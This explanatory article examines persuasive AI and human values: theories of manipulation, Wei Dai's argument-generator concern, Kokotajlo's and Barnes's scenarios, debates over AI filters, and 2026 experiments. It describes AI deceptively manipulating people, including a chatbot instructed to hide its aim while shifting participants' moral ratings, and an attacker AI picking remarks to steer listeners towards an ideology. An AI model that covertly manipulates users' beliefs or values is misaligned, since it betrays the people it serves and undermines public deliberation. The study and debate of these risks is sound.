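# Persuasive AI, Human Values and Public Discussion

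## Values, persuasion and manipulation

Persuasive AI is software that changes what people believe, like, care about or do by writing or talking to them. Nearly all of it now runs on language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can write and converse. Chatbots are products built on these models. A language model can argue for almost any conclusion and fit the argument to the reader. One worry is that individuals' values might shift in ways they would reject if they understood how it happened. Another is that discussion could suffer, because people may have less reason to listen to arguments at all once a convincing one is available for everything. Psychologists and philosophers worked on the ideas behind both worries long before chatbots existed, and many disputes about the evidence are about which of those ideas an experiment measured.

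### Beliefs, attitudes, values and standards

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) introduces value conflict with the case of someone who is offered a better-paid job in another city but whose partner wants to stay where they are. If the person discusses the offer with a friend, the friend might correct a factual belief, for instance by pointing out that rents in the new city will take up most of the raise. Or the friend might change an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, by making the new employer sound unpleasant.

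The friend might also change the person's object-level values, meaning what they care about or judge right and wrong, such as how much they care about getting ahead compared with staying loyal to a partner. And the friend might change the standard the person uses to revise those values. Someone who used to trust a change of heart only after it had lasted a few months might start trusting whatever they feel most strongly at the moment.

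Any of these could lead someone to sign the same contract, so the decision alone does not show what changed. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, distinguish attitudes from values by scope. An attitude can concern anything from a mosquito to capitalism, and it can be positive or negative. A value is an abstract ideal that applies across situations, is nearly always positive, and is closer to a person's sense of who they are. People differ mostly in their value priorities, the relative weight they give to each value. Nearly everyone wants both success and a happy partner, for example, but people weigh the two differently.

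### How researchers measure values

One common way to measure values is to describe an act, such as breaking a promise to a dying friend, and ask people how wrong it is on a scale such as 1 to 7. This method is quick and close to everyday moral talk. But a rating can drop because the reader now believes that the act harmed nobody, which is a change in factual belief. A shift in wrongness ratings is therefore only indirect evidence of a shift in values.

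The other main method comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined values as "transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" in a person's life. His current theory lists nineteen values. Its questionnaire, which Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) describe in detail, has 57 items, three for each value, and never uses the word "values". Each item describes a person in one sentence, such as "It is important to her to care for nature", which appears in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*. Respondents mark how much this person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Four of the six options express some degree of likeness, because hardly anyone rejects a value outright and the useful distinctions are among the favourable answers.

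Schwartz arranges the nineteen values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as pleasure and excitement, are easy to pursue in the same act, while values on opposite sides, such as excitement and security, usually are not. Researchers often group the nineteen into four broad values and then into two halves, one with a personal focus and one with a social focus.

| Broad value | Examples of what it includes | Focus |
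|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Achievement; power over people and resources | Personal |
| Openness to change | Freedom of thought and action; excitement | Personal |
| Conservation | Security; tradition; obeying rules | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Care for those close by; justice for all; protecting nature | Social |

Personal focus includes thinking for oneself, so it is not the same as selfishness. In the job example, advancement belongs to self-enhancement, and loyalty to the partner belongs to self-transcendence, which is directly opposite on the circle.

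The theory has held up well. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested it on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and found the predicted order around the circle, although the questionnaire measured only fifteen of the nineteen values reliably in the vast majority of groups. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, tested it on 9,590 people in China and could measure all nineteen values and the four broad ones. The questionnaire relies on self-report, and people may describe themselves as they would like to be.

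### How to read an effect

The simplest unit is the scale point, which is one step on the answer scale. An average shift of 0.4 points on a six-point scale could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that four in ten people moved a full point and the rest did not move.

If support for a policy rises from 40% to 44% of voters, it has risen by four percentage points, or four more supporters in every hundred voters. Some persuasion studies, however, measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and call each step a percentage point. An average rise of four points on that scale does not mean that four people in a hundred changed sides, because most participants may only have become a little less opposed.

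A standardised effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. This makes results on different scales comparable. Cohen's *d* is the usual version. Glass's *d* uses the standard deviation of the control group, the people not exposed to the influence being tested. Rahman and colleagues report one shift as 0.31 to 0.43 scale points and as a Glass's *d* of 0.37 to 0.51, so the standard deviation in their control group must have been about 0.84 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 puts the average person in the treated group above about 58% of the control group, and a *d* of 0.5 above about 69%. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

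Labels such as "small" and "large" for effect sizes mislead when the sample is tiny. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) lists effects of around 2, very large by any convention, from a study of four people who spent 180 days in a space simulation. The labels also mislead about importance, since a small shift across a whole electorate can matter more than a large one in a classroom.

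### How stable values are

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. It compared how each person ranked nine values at the start and at the end, using a correlation in which 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.61, with the highest among baby boomers (0.64) and the lowest among millennials (0.48). *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years and found that values still changed up to about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. With age, people came to care more about others and about order, and less about status.

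Leijen and colleagues also checked whether Dutch respondents who rated a value highly compared with everyone else still did so later. The average correlation between earlier and later ratings was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. Most of the change in people's relative positions had already happened within the first year, which looks more like noise in how people answer on a given day than slow change in what they care about. A before-and-after difference in a short experiment without a control condition is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed a person's values.

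Deliberate interventions do change how people answer questions about their values. Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments, and the most instructive is by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*. In half an hour, students read evidence on the benefits of helping, ticked off kind acts on a checklist, recalled a time they had helped someone and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. A control group did similar exercises about personality. The importance that students gave to caring for others rose by a *d* of 0.53, and a separate experiment still found an effect of 0.43 after four weeks. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a persistence (the share of an effect that remains later) of roughly 80%, though the figures come from different students. The three experiments included only 142 students. The purpose of the exercise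 was also fairly easy to guess, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Values that are steady over a decade can shift within thirty minutes, and one explanation is that the exercise only brings a value to mind. If so, the long-run order of values stays the same and the effect fades. A temporary effect can still matter, because the values active at the moment of choice best predict the choice, and the person with the job offer may have to answer by Friday, before the effect is gone.

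Another explanation is that people seldom have to defend their values, and so have few arguments ready. Hanel and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attack on the value of equality shifted attitudes to affirmative action more than a direct attack on affirmative action did. In related work, people who had first thought through the reasons for and against equality held on to it better when they then read an essay against it. If this explanation is right, values were stable in the Dutch and German panels partly because people rarely face a serious attempt to change them. Hanel and colleagues also report the opposing view of Manfredo and others that values are too deeply rooted in social circumstances for persuasion to shift them across a whole society.

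### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change beliefs, attitudes, values or behaviour through communication, whether the means are fair or unfair. Some philosophers use the word only for fair means. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, prefer the broad sense, partly because a person or model instructed to change someone's mind will probably use both. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving it something to assess. Philosophers disagree about how to make this working definition more precise, and *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes the main attempts.

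On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as people imagine, but it almost certainly doesn't. Taken literally, the account leaves out guilt trips and nagging, since the victim of a guilt trip may think very hard about what to do. If the account is broadened to cover every non-rational influence, graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body count as manipulation, and so does even an appeal to the Golden Rule that works by getting people to imagine how something would feel.

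Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold instead that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily notice. This definition fits much online advertising, but it fits poorly with a teenager who nags for a phone, because the teenager's method and aim are both obvious.

Michael Klenk argues that the manipulator's fault is indifference. A manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person any real reason to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. A campaign that tests a thousand messages and keeps whichever ones persuade people would count as manipulative on this account, even if every message it kept were true. But indifference is a state of mind, and it is doubtful that software has one, so the charge of manipulation may have to fall on whoever built or deployed it.

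The choice between these accounts affects how much a clear label on a chatbot helps. If manipulation is wrong because it involves hiding, the label removes much of the wrong, but if it is wrong because it involves indifference, a labelled chatbot can manipulate just as well as an unlabelled one.

Selective use of true facts is hard to classify on all three accounts. Suppose a recruiter truthfully tells a candidate with a job offer that the salary is high, that staff win promotion quickly and that there is a fast train home at weekends, but leaves out that half of last year's recruits have quit. The recruiter doesn't bypass the candidate's reason, because the candidate has plenty of facts to weigh. The omission is hidden, but every adult knows that recruiters choose what to mention. On Klenk's account, whether this is manipulation depends on whether the recruiter cares if the job suits this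 candidate, so the same words could be manipulative from one recruiter and acceptable from another. Jones and Bergen use selective facts as an example of why there may be no clear line between persuasion and manipulation.

The recruiter could reply that nobody can say everything, so every speaker selects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of slanted framing with the analogy of a crowded subway car. Passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Likewise, the need to select does not excuse every selection, though the analogy does not settle how much a speaker may leave out.

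### Which changes would a person endorse?

Value change is not bad in itself. Someone who starts to care about animals after reading a good argument about factory farming has changed their values, and so has someone who cares less about promotion after a year of nursing a parent. Few people would want protection from either experience. In her essays on *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann argues that AI should not cause illegitimate value change or block the legitimate kind. A system that only repeated a person's present values back to them could block legitimate change.

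Ammann holds that the legitimacy of a change in values depends on how it comes about, especially on whether the person steered it and could have stopped it. This is close to a standard philosophical idea of autonomy. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes autonomy as the capacity to examine one's basic desires and values, revise them where there is reason to, and act on those one endorses after reflection. So when an experiment detects a shift in someone's values, a further question is whether that person would endorse it on reflection.

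That question is hard because people reflect with the values they have. The essay *Choosing for Changing Selves I* considers the decision to become a parent. Having a child may well change what a person cares about, and it is unclear whether they should decide by their present values or by the ones they expect to have later. Approval afterwards proves little, since successful cults also have contented members. A better test is to tell people exactly how the change came about and see whether they still endorse it. Following Susser and colleagues, Jones and Bergen say that people persuaded by open argument can understand how and why they changed their minds, while people who discover they were manipulated feel "played". Even this test fails if the influence has also changed the standards people use to judge it.

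### What deliberation is for

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons to reach a considered view or a joint decision. In a democracy, its defenders expect it to bring out facts and interests that no single participant knew about, and to expose weak claims to objection before laws are based on them. They also expect it to give the losing side some reason to accept the result, because that side had its say and heard an answer.

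The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known account of why this might work. He argued that only the "unforced force" of the better argument should decide a proper discussion. Everyone with something relevant to say can take part, with an equal chance to speak and to object. Participants mean what they say, and neither threats nor money decide the outcome. In his view, a law is legitimate if those it affects could agree to it in such a discussion. Habermas knew that real parliaments and public meetings fall short of this standard and used it to criticise them. Iris Marion Young, an American political theorist, objected that the standard favours people whose education has taught them to argue calmly and in order, and that participants may mistake their fluency for the better argument.

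Deliberation can go wrong without anyone's values changing. If a developer paid actors to make up half the speakers at a town meeting about a new road and read out sound arguments, a resident might weigh the arguments sensibly and go home with an accurate view of the road but a false idea of what the neighbours think. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, proposes that persuaders in a deliberative democracy should appeal only to reasons they accept and emotions they share. The actors break that rule if they do not believe what they read out. It is hard to see how software that will argue either side on request could follow it.

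## Software that can argue for any conclusion

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, imagined a system that takes a conclusion the user wants to argue for, moral or otherwise, and a description of the audience. The system returns the arguments that this audience will find most convincing. Dai thought that once such systems existed, people could not take part in any discussion, online or offline, without "risking their object-level values being hijacked".

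The passage is two sentences from an online comment. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, quoted it at the head of an essay dated 20 November 2020, so it is at least two years older than ChatGPT. Dai left most of the reasoning unstated. Written out, the argument needs something like these premises:

1. For almost any conclusion and any audience, software will be able to find arguments that this audience finds convincing.
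2. Such arguments can change what people value, as well as what they believe about facts.
3. The software will succeed nearly as often with wrong conclusions as with right ones.
4. People in a discussion will not be able to screen out the misleading arguments.
5. Enough people will want to use the software on others.
6. A change of values that comes about in this way is bad for the person, even if they are content with it afterwards.

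If all six premises hold, anyone who joins a discussion risks having their values changed in a way they have reason to reject. Experiments can test how well the software works, whether arguments change values and whether listeners can protect themselves. How many people would use the software on others is also an empirical question. The premise about wrong conclusions is only partly empirical, because researchers can check which factual conclusions are wrong but would first have to agree on which moral conclusions are wrong. The last premise is a moral claim that experiments can't settle.

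Current language models are already a rough version of software that can argue for any conclusion. But for some conclusions, even the most convincing argument available may be a poor one. For example, probably no text would persuade a beekeeper that bees do not exist.

On the other hand, Dai's system needs only an argument that works on the audience its user specifies first, whose members are human and probably have a good deal in common. This avoids a difficulty with persuading everyone. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* makes the case that for every argument, however convincing it seems to us, at least one possible mind would reject it, because there are so many possible minds that a statement about all of them has an enormous number of chances to be false.

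Persuasive software can also affect offline discussion. Someone can read an argument on a screen, find it convincing and repeat it sincerely to friends. The friends then hear the software's best argument from someone they trust, so refusing to talk to chatbots would not protect them.

### Helpful systems and hostile ones

In 2018 Dai described two ways AI could corrupt human values. In one, helpful AI does it by accident. A system that works as its makers hoped might give people so much power, or such unfamiliar choices, that their moral ideas no longer apply or give more or less random answers. It might offer pleasures that some part of a person cannot resist, as video games and social media already do in a weaker form. Or someone might sincerely ask for help with a moral question and get an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. This could happen if developers train a system on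 users' approval, because a wrong answer that satisfies the user earns the same reward as a right one.

People could also do it on purpose. Dai expected many AIs to serve different owners, each of whom gains by pushing other people's values in a convenient direction, even when those people lose more than the owner gains. Attackers would have an advantage because they can easily measure success by asking the target or watching what the target does, then keep whatever worked. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody has a good measure of that. The philosophers' disagreement about what counts as manipulation is therefore also an engineering problem, because training a manipulation detector requires correctly labelled examples.

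Dai also saw an imbalance between people who are sure of their values and people who are not. Someone who wants only to increase the glory of their god can tell an AI to block every message that might change their mind, but a person who suspects they are wrong about some moral questions has to keep listening, which leaves them exposed to manipulation. If Dai is right, this imbalance would favour people with simple, fixed values, whatever those values were.

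### Adversarial examples

Dai's reason for expecting weak spots in human values came from machine learning. An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a trained system fail. Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to see can make an image classifier label a school bus an ostrich. The attacker searches for these changes by altering the picture slightly, seeing which way the classifier's answer moves, and repeating. The classifier does well on ordinary photographs because it learned from them, but the search finds images on which that training doesn't help.

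In Dai's analogy, people learned their values in a small range of situations, and their judgements may be close to random outside that range. An AI that tries to find out what someone wants most is in effect searching a huge space of options for the ones that score highest by that person's values. Some of those options may fall outside the range in which the person can judge well.

The analogy has at least three weaknesses. A photograph shows either a bus or an ostrich, so a classifier can be wrong about it. But a person's values seem to be their own standard, and one of Dai's readers asked how a value system could then be wrong. Dai replied that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood about familiar situations, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one produced by a cosmic ray striking the brain. A random extrapolation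 to unfamiliar situations seems more like the value produced by the cosmic ray. Dai was appealing to intuition and admitted to having no formal account.

People can also use slow, explicit reasoning to catch a mistake that a quick reaction missed, and a gut feeling that killing is wrong can stop someone who has reasoned their way to a massacre. Dai accepted that reasoning and gut feeling check each other, but noted that both can fail in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want. Cults and Nazism may be cases in which human persuaders overcame both without software.

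The third weakness is that an attacker can test millions of altered pictures on a copy of a classifier, but can't copy a person and replay the same conversation with a million variations. For this reason, Kokotajlo thought that inputs which reliably make their target switch sides would probably work on AIs and not on humans. The nearest substitute is to practise on many people who resemble the target. This may partly work, since pictures altered to fool one classifier often fool others of a different design.

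So the analogy gives a reason to look for such weak spots, but it is not much evidence that a short text could overturn an ordinary reader's values. Dai's argument doesn't require such a text, because an ordinary bad argument would be enough if the reader could not see what was wrong with it.

### What a convincing argument proves

Suppose, for illustration, that convincing arguments exist for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A convincing argument is then four times as likely to exist for a true claim as for a false one. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the argument counts as evidence. A listener who initially thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true should raise that to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20), or 80%, after hearing a convincing argument for it.

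Now suppose that software raises the two figures to 95% and 90%. False claims gain much more than true claims, most of which already had good arguments. The same listener should move only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

| | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| True claims with a convincing argument | 80% | 95% |
| False claims with a convincing argument | 20% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | about 1.06 |
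| Belief after one convincing argument, starting at 50% | 80% | about 51% |
| Belief after three independent ones | about 98% | about 54% |

A hypothetical listener hears 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and accepts every claim that comes with a convincing argument. Before the software is available, the listener accepts 80 true claims and 20 false ones. Afterwards, the listener accepts 95 true claims and 90 false ones. The share of accepted claims that are true falls from four in five to about half, even though each argument feels just as convincing as before.

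The software's failures become more informative than its successes. If it cannot produce a convincing argument for a claim, the listener's confidence in that claim should drop from 50% to 33%, a much bigger change than the rise to 51% when it succeeds. But in this example the software fails for only 15 of the 200 claims, so listeners would rarely get this evidence.

If listeners go on trusting arguments as they used to, anyone with the software can lead them to almost any conclusion, which puts their values at risk. If they lower their trust to what the evidence justifies, they are safe, but they stop learning from argument, even from honest people with sound arguments. They then lose much of the reason for having the discussion. Many people would probably combine the two in the worst way, trusting arguments for what they already think and suspecting the rest.

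*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and that problems in training may well leave such systems unreliable about the truth. The spread of their arguments would then undermine people's warrant for beliefs they had formed through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. If someone sees a red wall and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it, they lose their reason for thinking the wall is red, even if it is. Similarly, someone who has met only sound arguments could lose the right to rely on them, because they cannot tell that the arguments were sound. The paper also expects such AI to intensify motivated reasoning, since anyone who hopes that something is true could request a good case for it.

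This conclusion applies only when a listener has no test of an argument except whether it seems convincing. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, and a driver can go and see whether a bridge is closed. Such claims keep their support no matter who argued for them or why. Moral claims can rarely be checked this way, so the damage should be worst in the discussions that Dai had in mind.

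### When the claim is about values

The calculation also assumes that each claim is true or false. It is unclear what would take the place of "true" when someone argues that loyalty to a partner should count for more than advancement at work.

Some philosophers hold that moral claims are true or false, like claims about bridges, and the example applies to that view unchanged. Those who disagree can replace "true" with "what the listener would endorse after reflecting well". The arithmetic stays the same, but the invented figures would then mean that convincing arguments exist for 80% of the value changes a person would endorse after reflecting well and for 20% of those they would reject.

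People eventually learn how often convincing arguments about facts misled them, and they can adjust. They can't do this for values, because there are no established answers to check against. A listener may therefore be unable to tell whether the likelihood ratio for moral arguments is 4 or 1.06, or whether it fell last year. The listener also needs to know what "reflecting well" means, and the software may have changed their standards for that too.

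Dai thinks solving this problem would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. People would need an account of the right way to reflect on values that was convincing enough for everyone to agree with it. But very persuasive software might also get everyone to agree with a mistaken account, so people would need some other evidence that the account was correct. The breakthrough might have to come before such software exists, while agreement is still some evidence of correctness.

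Dai also observes that people partly use moral views to gain status, and that admitting this lowers their status, so discussions of morality tend to leave it out. A person who adopts a fashionable moral view may sincerely say that the arguments persuaded them. This makes it harder to say how much persuasive arguments would corrupt moral learning, because some of what looks like moral learning today may be status-seeking.

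### Ideologies, companions and the size of the risk

Kokotajlo treated Dai's argument generator as one of many persuasion tools, most of which already existed in weak form. Campaigns use software to test which messages work. Feeds determine what people read. Chatbots talk to the target directly, while a "coach" would analyze everything its user knows about someone and advise the user on how to persuade them. In an example Kokotajlo made up, a coach has learned from past conversations that people of a certain type get flustered when challenged to justify their prejudice against machine consciousness. If the speaker then sounds sympathetic and changes the subject, half of them go along with an argument for machine rights a week later, compared with 10% otherwise. No human persuader could gather enough cases to discover this pattern.

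Kokotajlo expected ideologies to be the main users. A movement could use the tools to recruit outsiders and to keep its own members faithful. Larger movements have more money and data, so they would build better tools and grow faster, probably leaving fewer and stronger ideologies. The tools would not have to be very good to have a large effect. If software made a movement's messages spread 10% faster at each round of sharing, the messages would reach about 2.6 times as many people after ten rounds. A reader pointed out, and Kokotajlo agreed, that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, which would also make debate and cooperation harder.

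Kokotajlo thought that the tools would improve slowly, that defences would improve as well, and that society's ability to work out what is true would get only modestly worse. Kokotajlo put the chance that this problem matters more than AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at 5%.

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea in 2021, before chatbots had a mass audience, and shifted attention from arguments to relationships. Barnes doubted that a stranger, human or artificial, could easily talk people into important changes. Friends and partners have far more influence, but persuaders have never been able to provide them to millions of people. AI companions and assistants would remove that limit. Barnes described a companion that, after some months, affects its user's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner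 would, except that someone else controls the companion's opinions.

An assistant could gain influence without charm. Its correct answers about trains, recipes and tax forms, which the user can check, could lead the user to trust it on questions they cannot check. Barnes also set a much harder test, in which people know that an AI may lie to them and can fake videos, and they talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if they then have an even chance of trusting it above every other source for the next few days.

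Barnes worried that parents and communities would respond by letting in only material that fits their own views, for fear that someone else's AI might persuade them first. This is the distrustful side of the dilemma at the scale of a society, where groups can no longer reason with each other. Barnes judged the threat to be perhaps a tenth as large as the standard alignment failure scenarios, but still worth working on.

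Other estimates are lower. An alignment researcher who debated the point with Dai put the chance that AI persuasion causes an existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) at about one in a thousand, a hundredth of the figure for alignment failure. For that to happen, people must choose to use AI this way, the persuasion must overcome defences against it, and the result must be irreversible. The researcher also estimated that similar conversations would turn up 10 to 300 other risks that sounded equally plausible, and they cannot all be likely. Dai thought the risk from alignment failure was at most five times the risk from AI persuasion. These figures are guesses and cover only existential catastrophe, but a lasting loss of trust in argument could do a lot of damage without causing one.

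### Group loyalty, open debate and vigilance

Benquo, a commenter whose reply Kokotajlo quotes beside Dai's remark, suggested that most people may already live in the world Dai fears. For them, taking an argument at face value has never been a way to learn, and it leaves them open to manipulation. They ignore clever talk and judge whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy by signs of group membership that are hard to fake.

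Kokotajlo accepted that this has been partly true for thousands of years and replied that better persuasion tools would make it more so. Benquo's point suggests that a society can survive much distrust. But it does little to help people who still change their minds because of arguments, and much of science and law depends on them. It is also unclear how long the signs will stay hard to fake. Language models imitate a group's vocabulary and grievances very well, so the signs are already easy to fake in writing. Signs that depend on years of acquaintance should stay hard to fake for longer, which would favour small groups whose members know each other but do little for a debate among strangers.

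On the invented figures, open debate still favours the truth when every side has the software, but it settles far fewer disputes. This only partly supports the more hopeful reply that the truth will win once everyone has it. Suppose a listener hears the best case for a claim and the best case against it, and that whether one is convincing does not depend on the other. Before the software, only one side has a convincing case in 68% of disputes, and that side is right 94% of the time. With the software, both sides have a convincing case in about 86% of disputes, and the listener learns nothing from them. Only one side has a convincing case in 14%, and that side is right 68% of the time.

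The model is crude, because it treats every argument as either convincing or not. Real listeners compare arguments, and if the best argument for a truth usually beats the best argument for a falsehood, debate could work well even when both are impressive. Kokotajlo thought this possible but unlikely, since two decades of internet use had not produced it. One reader objected that print and radio were also controlled by a few people at first and became more truthful as more people contributed. Kokotajlo answered that science, business and sports betting do seem to move towards the truth over time, while religion and politics do not. In sports betting, the result of the match settles the bet, and people who were wrong lose money. Kokotajlo allowed that well-chosen rules of debate might have a similar effect in some other areas.

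The hope also assumes that all sides have the software. The philosopher Robin McKenna, in *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025), doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than people, but worries that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", McKenna's term for the arguments people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. Whoever can afford to build and run the system could produce arguments in any quantity, even if each was no better than a human's. This would be a problem even if every argument were honest, because the owners would choose which conclusions got a good defence.

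A good defence from a paid or automated advocate is still some evidence for a claim, because most false claims are hard to defend well. The details of the defence are stronger evidence. If a prosecutor produces ten witnesses and footage from several cameras, the jury should take notice, provided somebody checks that the witnesses and the footage are real. If the best the prosecutor can offer is a fight the accused had at school, the jury should become more confident that the accused is innocent. It helps to compare the advocate's argument with what the advocate could have produced for a false claim.

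This reply is correct but limited, and the 51% in the example already includes it. A sensible habit that follows from it is to ask the same software for the opposite case and see whether it is just as good. This works best when the arguments rest on checkable facts. An argument that loyalty matters more than success does not rest on such facts, and a person who reads the opposite case is exposed to a second set of optimised arguments.

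The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers evidence against the idea that people are easy to fool. If listeners believed whatever they were told, speakers would exploit them, and over evolutionary time people would have done better not to listen at all. Human communication survived, so listeners must have some protection. Mercier and colleagues call this protection epistemic vigilance. People look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or does not have their interests at heart. This fits the evidence that propaganda and advertising usually shift attitudes very little. For AI, McKenna infers that there may be a limit to how far anyone can persuade people, and that better technology would not raise it.

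Mercier's argument is strong against stories in which a single message transforms a reader, but weaker against Barnes's assistant, which earns trust by being reliable on everyday matters. Vigilance also evolved for human speakers, whose interests a listener can often guess. A chatbot shows no signs of nervousness, and it serves the interests of a company or client that the user never meets.

It is also unclear what kind of vigilance people have. If they can tell good arguments from bad ones, both individuals and public discussion are fairly safe. If they mostly resist whatever comes from outside their circle, the same resistance that protects their values also keeps them from learning much from strangers. Propaganda would have small effects in either case, so finding small effects doesn't settle the question. A better test would compare how far people's views move when equally skilled persuaders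 argue for right and for wrong answers.

### Personal AI filters

People might protect themselves from misleading arguments with an AI that reads incoming messages first, and then blocks the harmful ones or adds a warning. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defended a version of this idea in an exchange with Dai. He argued that defence is no harder than attack, as long as the defender's AI is as good as the attacker's. An attacker who writes many messages and sends the one most likely to mislead must be able to predict its effect. The defender's AI can make the same prediction and warn the reader about the likely mistake.

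Dai asked how this would work against an attack that looks like an ordinary conversation about right and wrong. Suppose that at each point the attacker's AI generates twenty remarks a sincere person might make, and picks the one that moves the listener furthest towards a chosen ideology. No single remark is suspicious. Any mistake in the reasoning may be a philosophical one that neither the listener nor the filter can recognise.

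Christiano replied that the filter could detect which way each remark pushes and, after a while, would detect that the errors all push in the same direction. But he conceded that the filter receives only the remark the attacker sent, not the nineteen others, so it may be unable to distinguish a rigged conversation from one in which honest reflection happens to lead steadily to the same place. He thought this problem arises mainly when the right answer depends on information that other people have and the listener's own AI lacks. He also suggested that people could put off difficult moral discussion until the period of rapid technological change was over, and meanwhile tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good.

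Another proposal is for the filter to flag messages that look one-sided and offer counterarguments. Dai answered that the counterarguments would also come from a very persuasive AI, and that people can fall for a bad counterargument as easily as for a bad argument. Friends might even stop sending each other their ideas, for fear that the recipient's AI would talk the recipient into the opposite view.

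Dai's deepest doubt concerns people who change their minds for good reasons. If a filter worked by modelling what a friend would normally say and flagging anything far outside that range, a person who reached a new moral view by honest thought would look like the victim of an attack. Their own AI might warn them that if they mention the idea, their friends' filters will rate them as less trustworthy and may block them. Early opponents of slavery would have set off a filter based only on their neighbours' common opinions. Moral change would come to depend on what the filters let through, and an error in the filters could last because anyone who proposed a correction would look like an attacker.

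Talking only to a few trusted people and machines avoids the filters' mistakes, but it gives up the outside criticism that people need to find their own mistakes. Barnes put more hope in people adopting assistants that reliably track the truth before strong persuasion tools arrive, because those assistants could then protect their users. If the persuasion tools come first, their owners can influence which assistants people regard as truthful.

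## Experiments on moral judgements and personal values

Dai's argument requires that arguments can change what people value. In 2026 several research groups tested whether a conversation with a chatbot does this. Most asked people before and after the chat how wrong an act was, or what someone in a dilemma should do. One group used Schwartz's questionnaire, which measures values more directly.

### Moral ratings in Hong Kong

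In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenes of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly or a judge taking a case against a friend. They had 13 seconds to rate how immoral the act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and then rated how much punishment it deserved. After each scene, they talked for five minutes with a chatbot running on Doubao, a language model from the Chinese company ByteDance, and then rated the scene again.

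For four of the scenes, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating. If the first rating was above 5, the midpoint of the scale, it argued for leniency, and if the rating was below 5, it argued for severity. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Its instructions were to appear neutral and never reveal which way it was pushing. To make an act seem less bad, it could mention the wrongdoer's motives or the pressure they were under. To make it seem worse, it could mention lasting harm or the duties of the wrongdoer's job. For the other four scenes, the chatbot discussed something unrelated to the act, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

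Ratings that the chatbot tried to raise rose from an average of 3.19 to 4.44, and those it tried to lower fell from 7.49 to 7.10. When participants rated the scenes again 14 to 16 days later, the averages were 4.67 and 6.97. Ratings of the small-talk scenes stayed at about 5.4 throughout. These figures cover only the 26 of the 47 follow-up participants who had given at least one rating below 5 that the chatbot could try to raise. Among all 47, the ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and then to 6.81 at the follow-up.

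Punishment ratings moved less. They shifted slightly in the chatbot's direction right after the chat, but this overall effect was gone two weeks later. The one exception was people whom the chatbot had pushed towards severity, who wanted clearly more punishment at the follow-up but, oddly, not right after the chat. Someone who had come to care more about fairness at work would presumably want harsher punishment for the manager straight away. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot's instructions targeted only immorality, and that people judge punishment separately from wrongness.

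They also conclude that participants did not notice the influence, because participants found the persuading chatbot and the small-talk chatbot about equally likeable and equally convincing. This is weak evidence, because it is unclear what "convincing" means for a chatbot that is chatting about cats. Asking participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their mind would have been a better test.

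The effect sizes in the paper are hard to use, so the changes in scale points are a safer guide. The largest follow-up effect is 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the results. A comparison of 51 people has a *d* of 0.181, but its test statistic, *t*(50) = 3.514, normally goes with an effect of about 0.49. The paper reports a *d* of 1.576 for the immediate rise of 1.25 points. Dividing that rise by the spread of the first ratings gives 1.4, and dividing it by the average spread of the two sets of ratings gives about 0.95.

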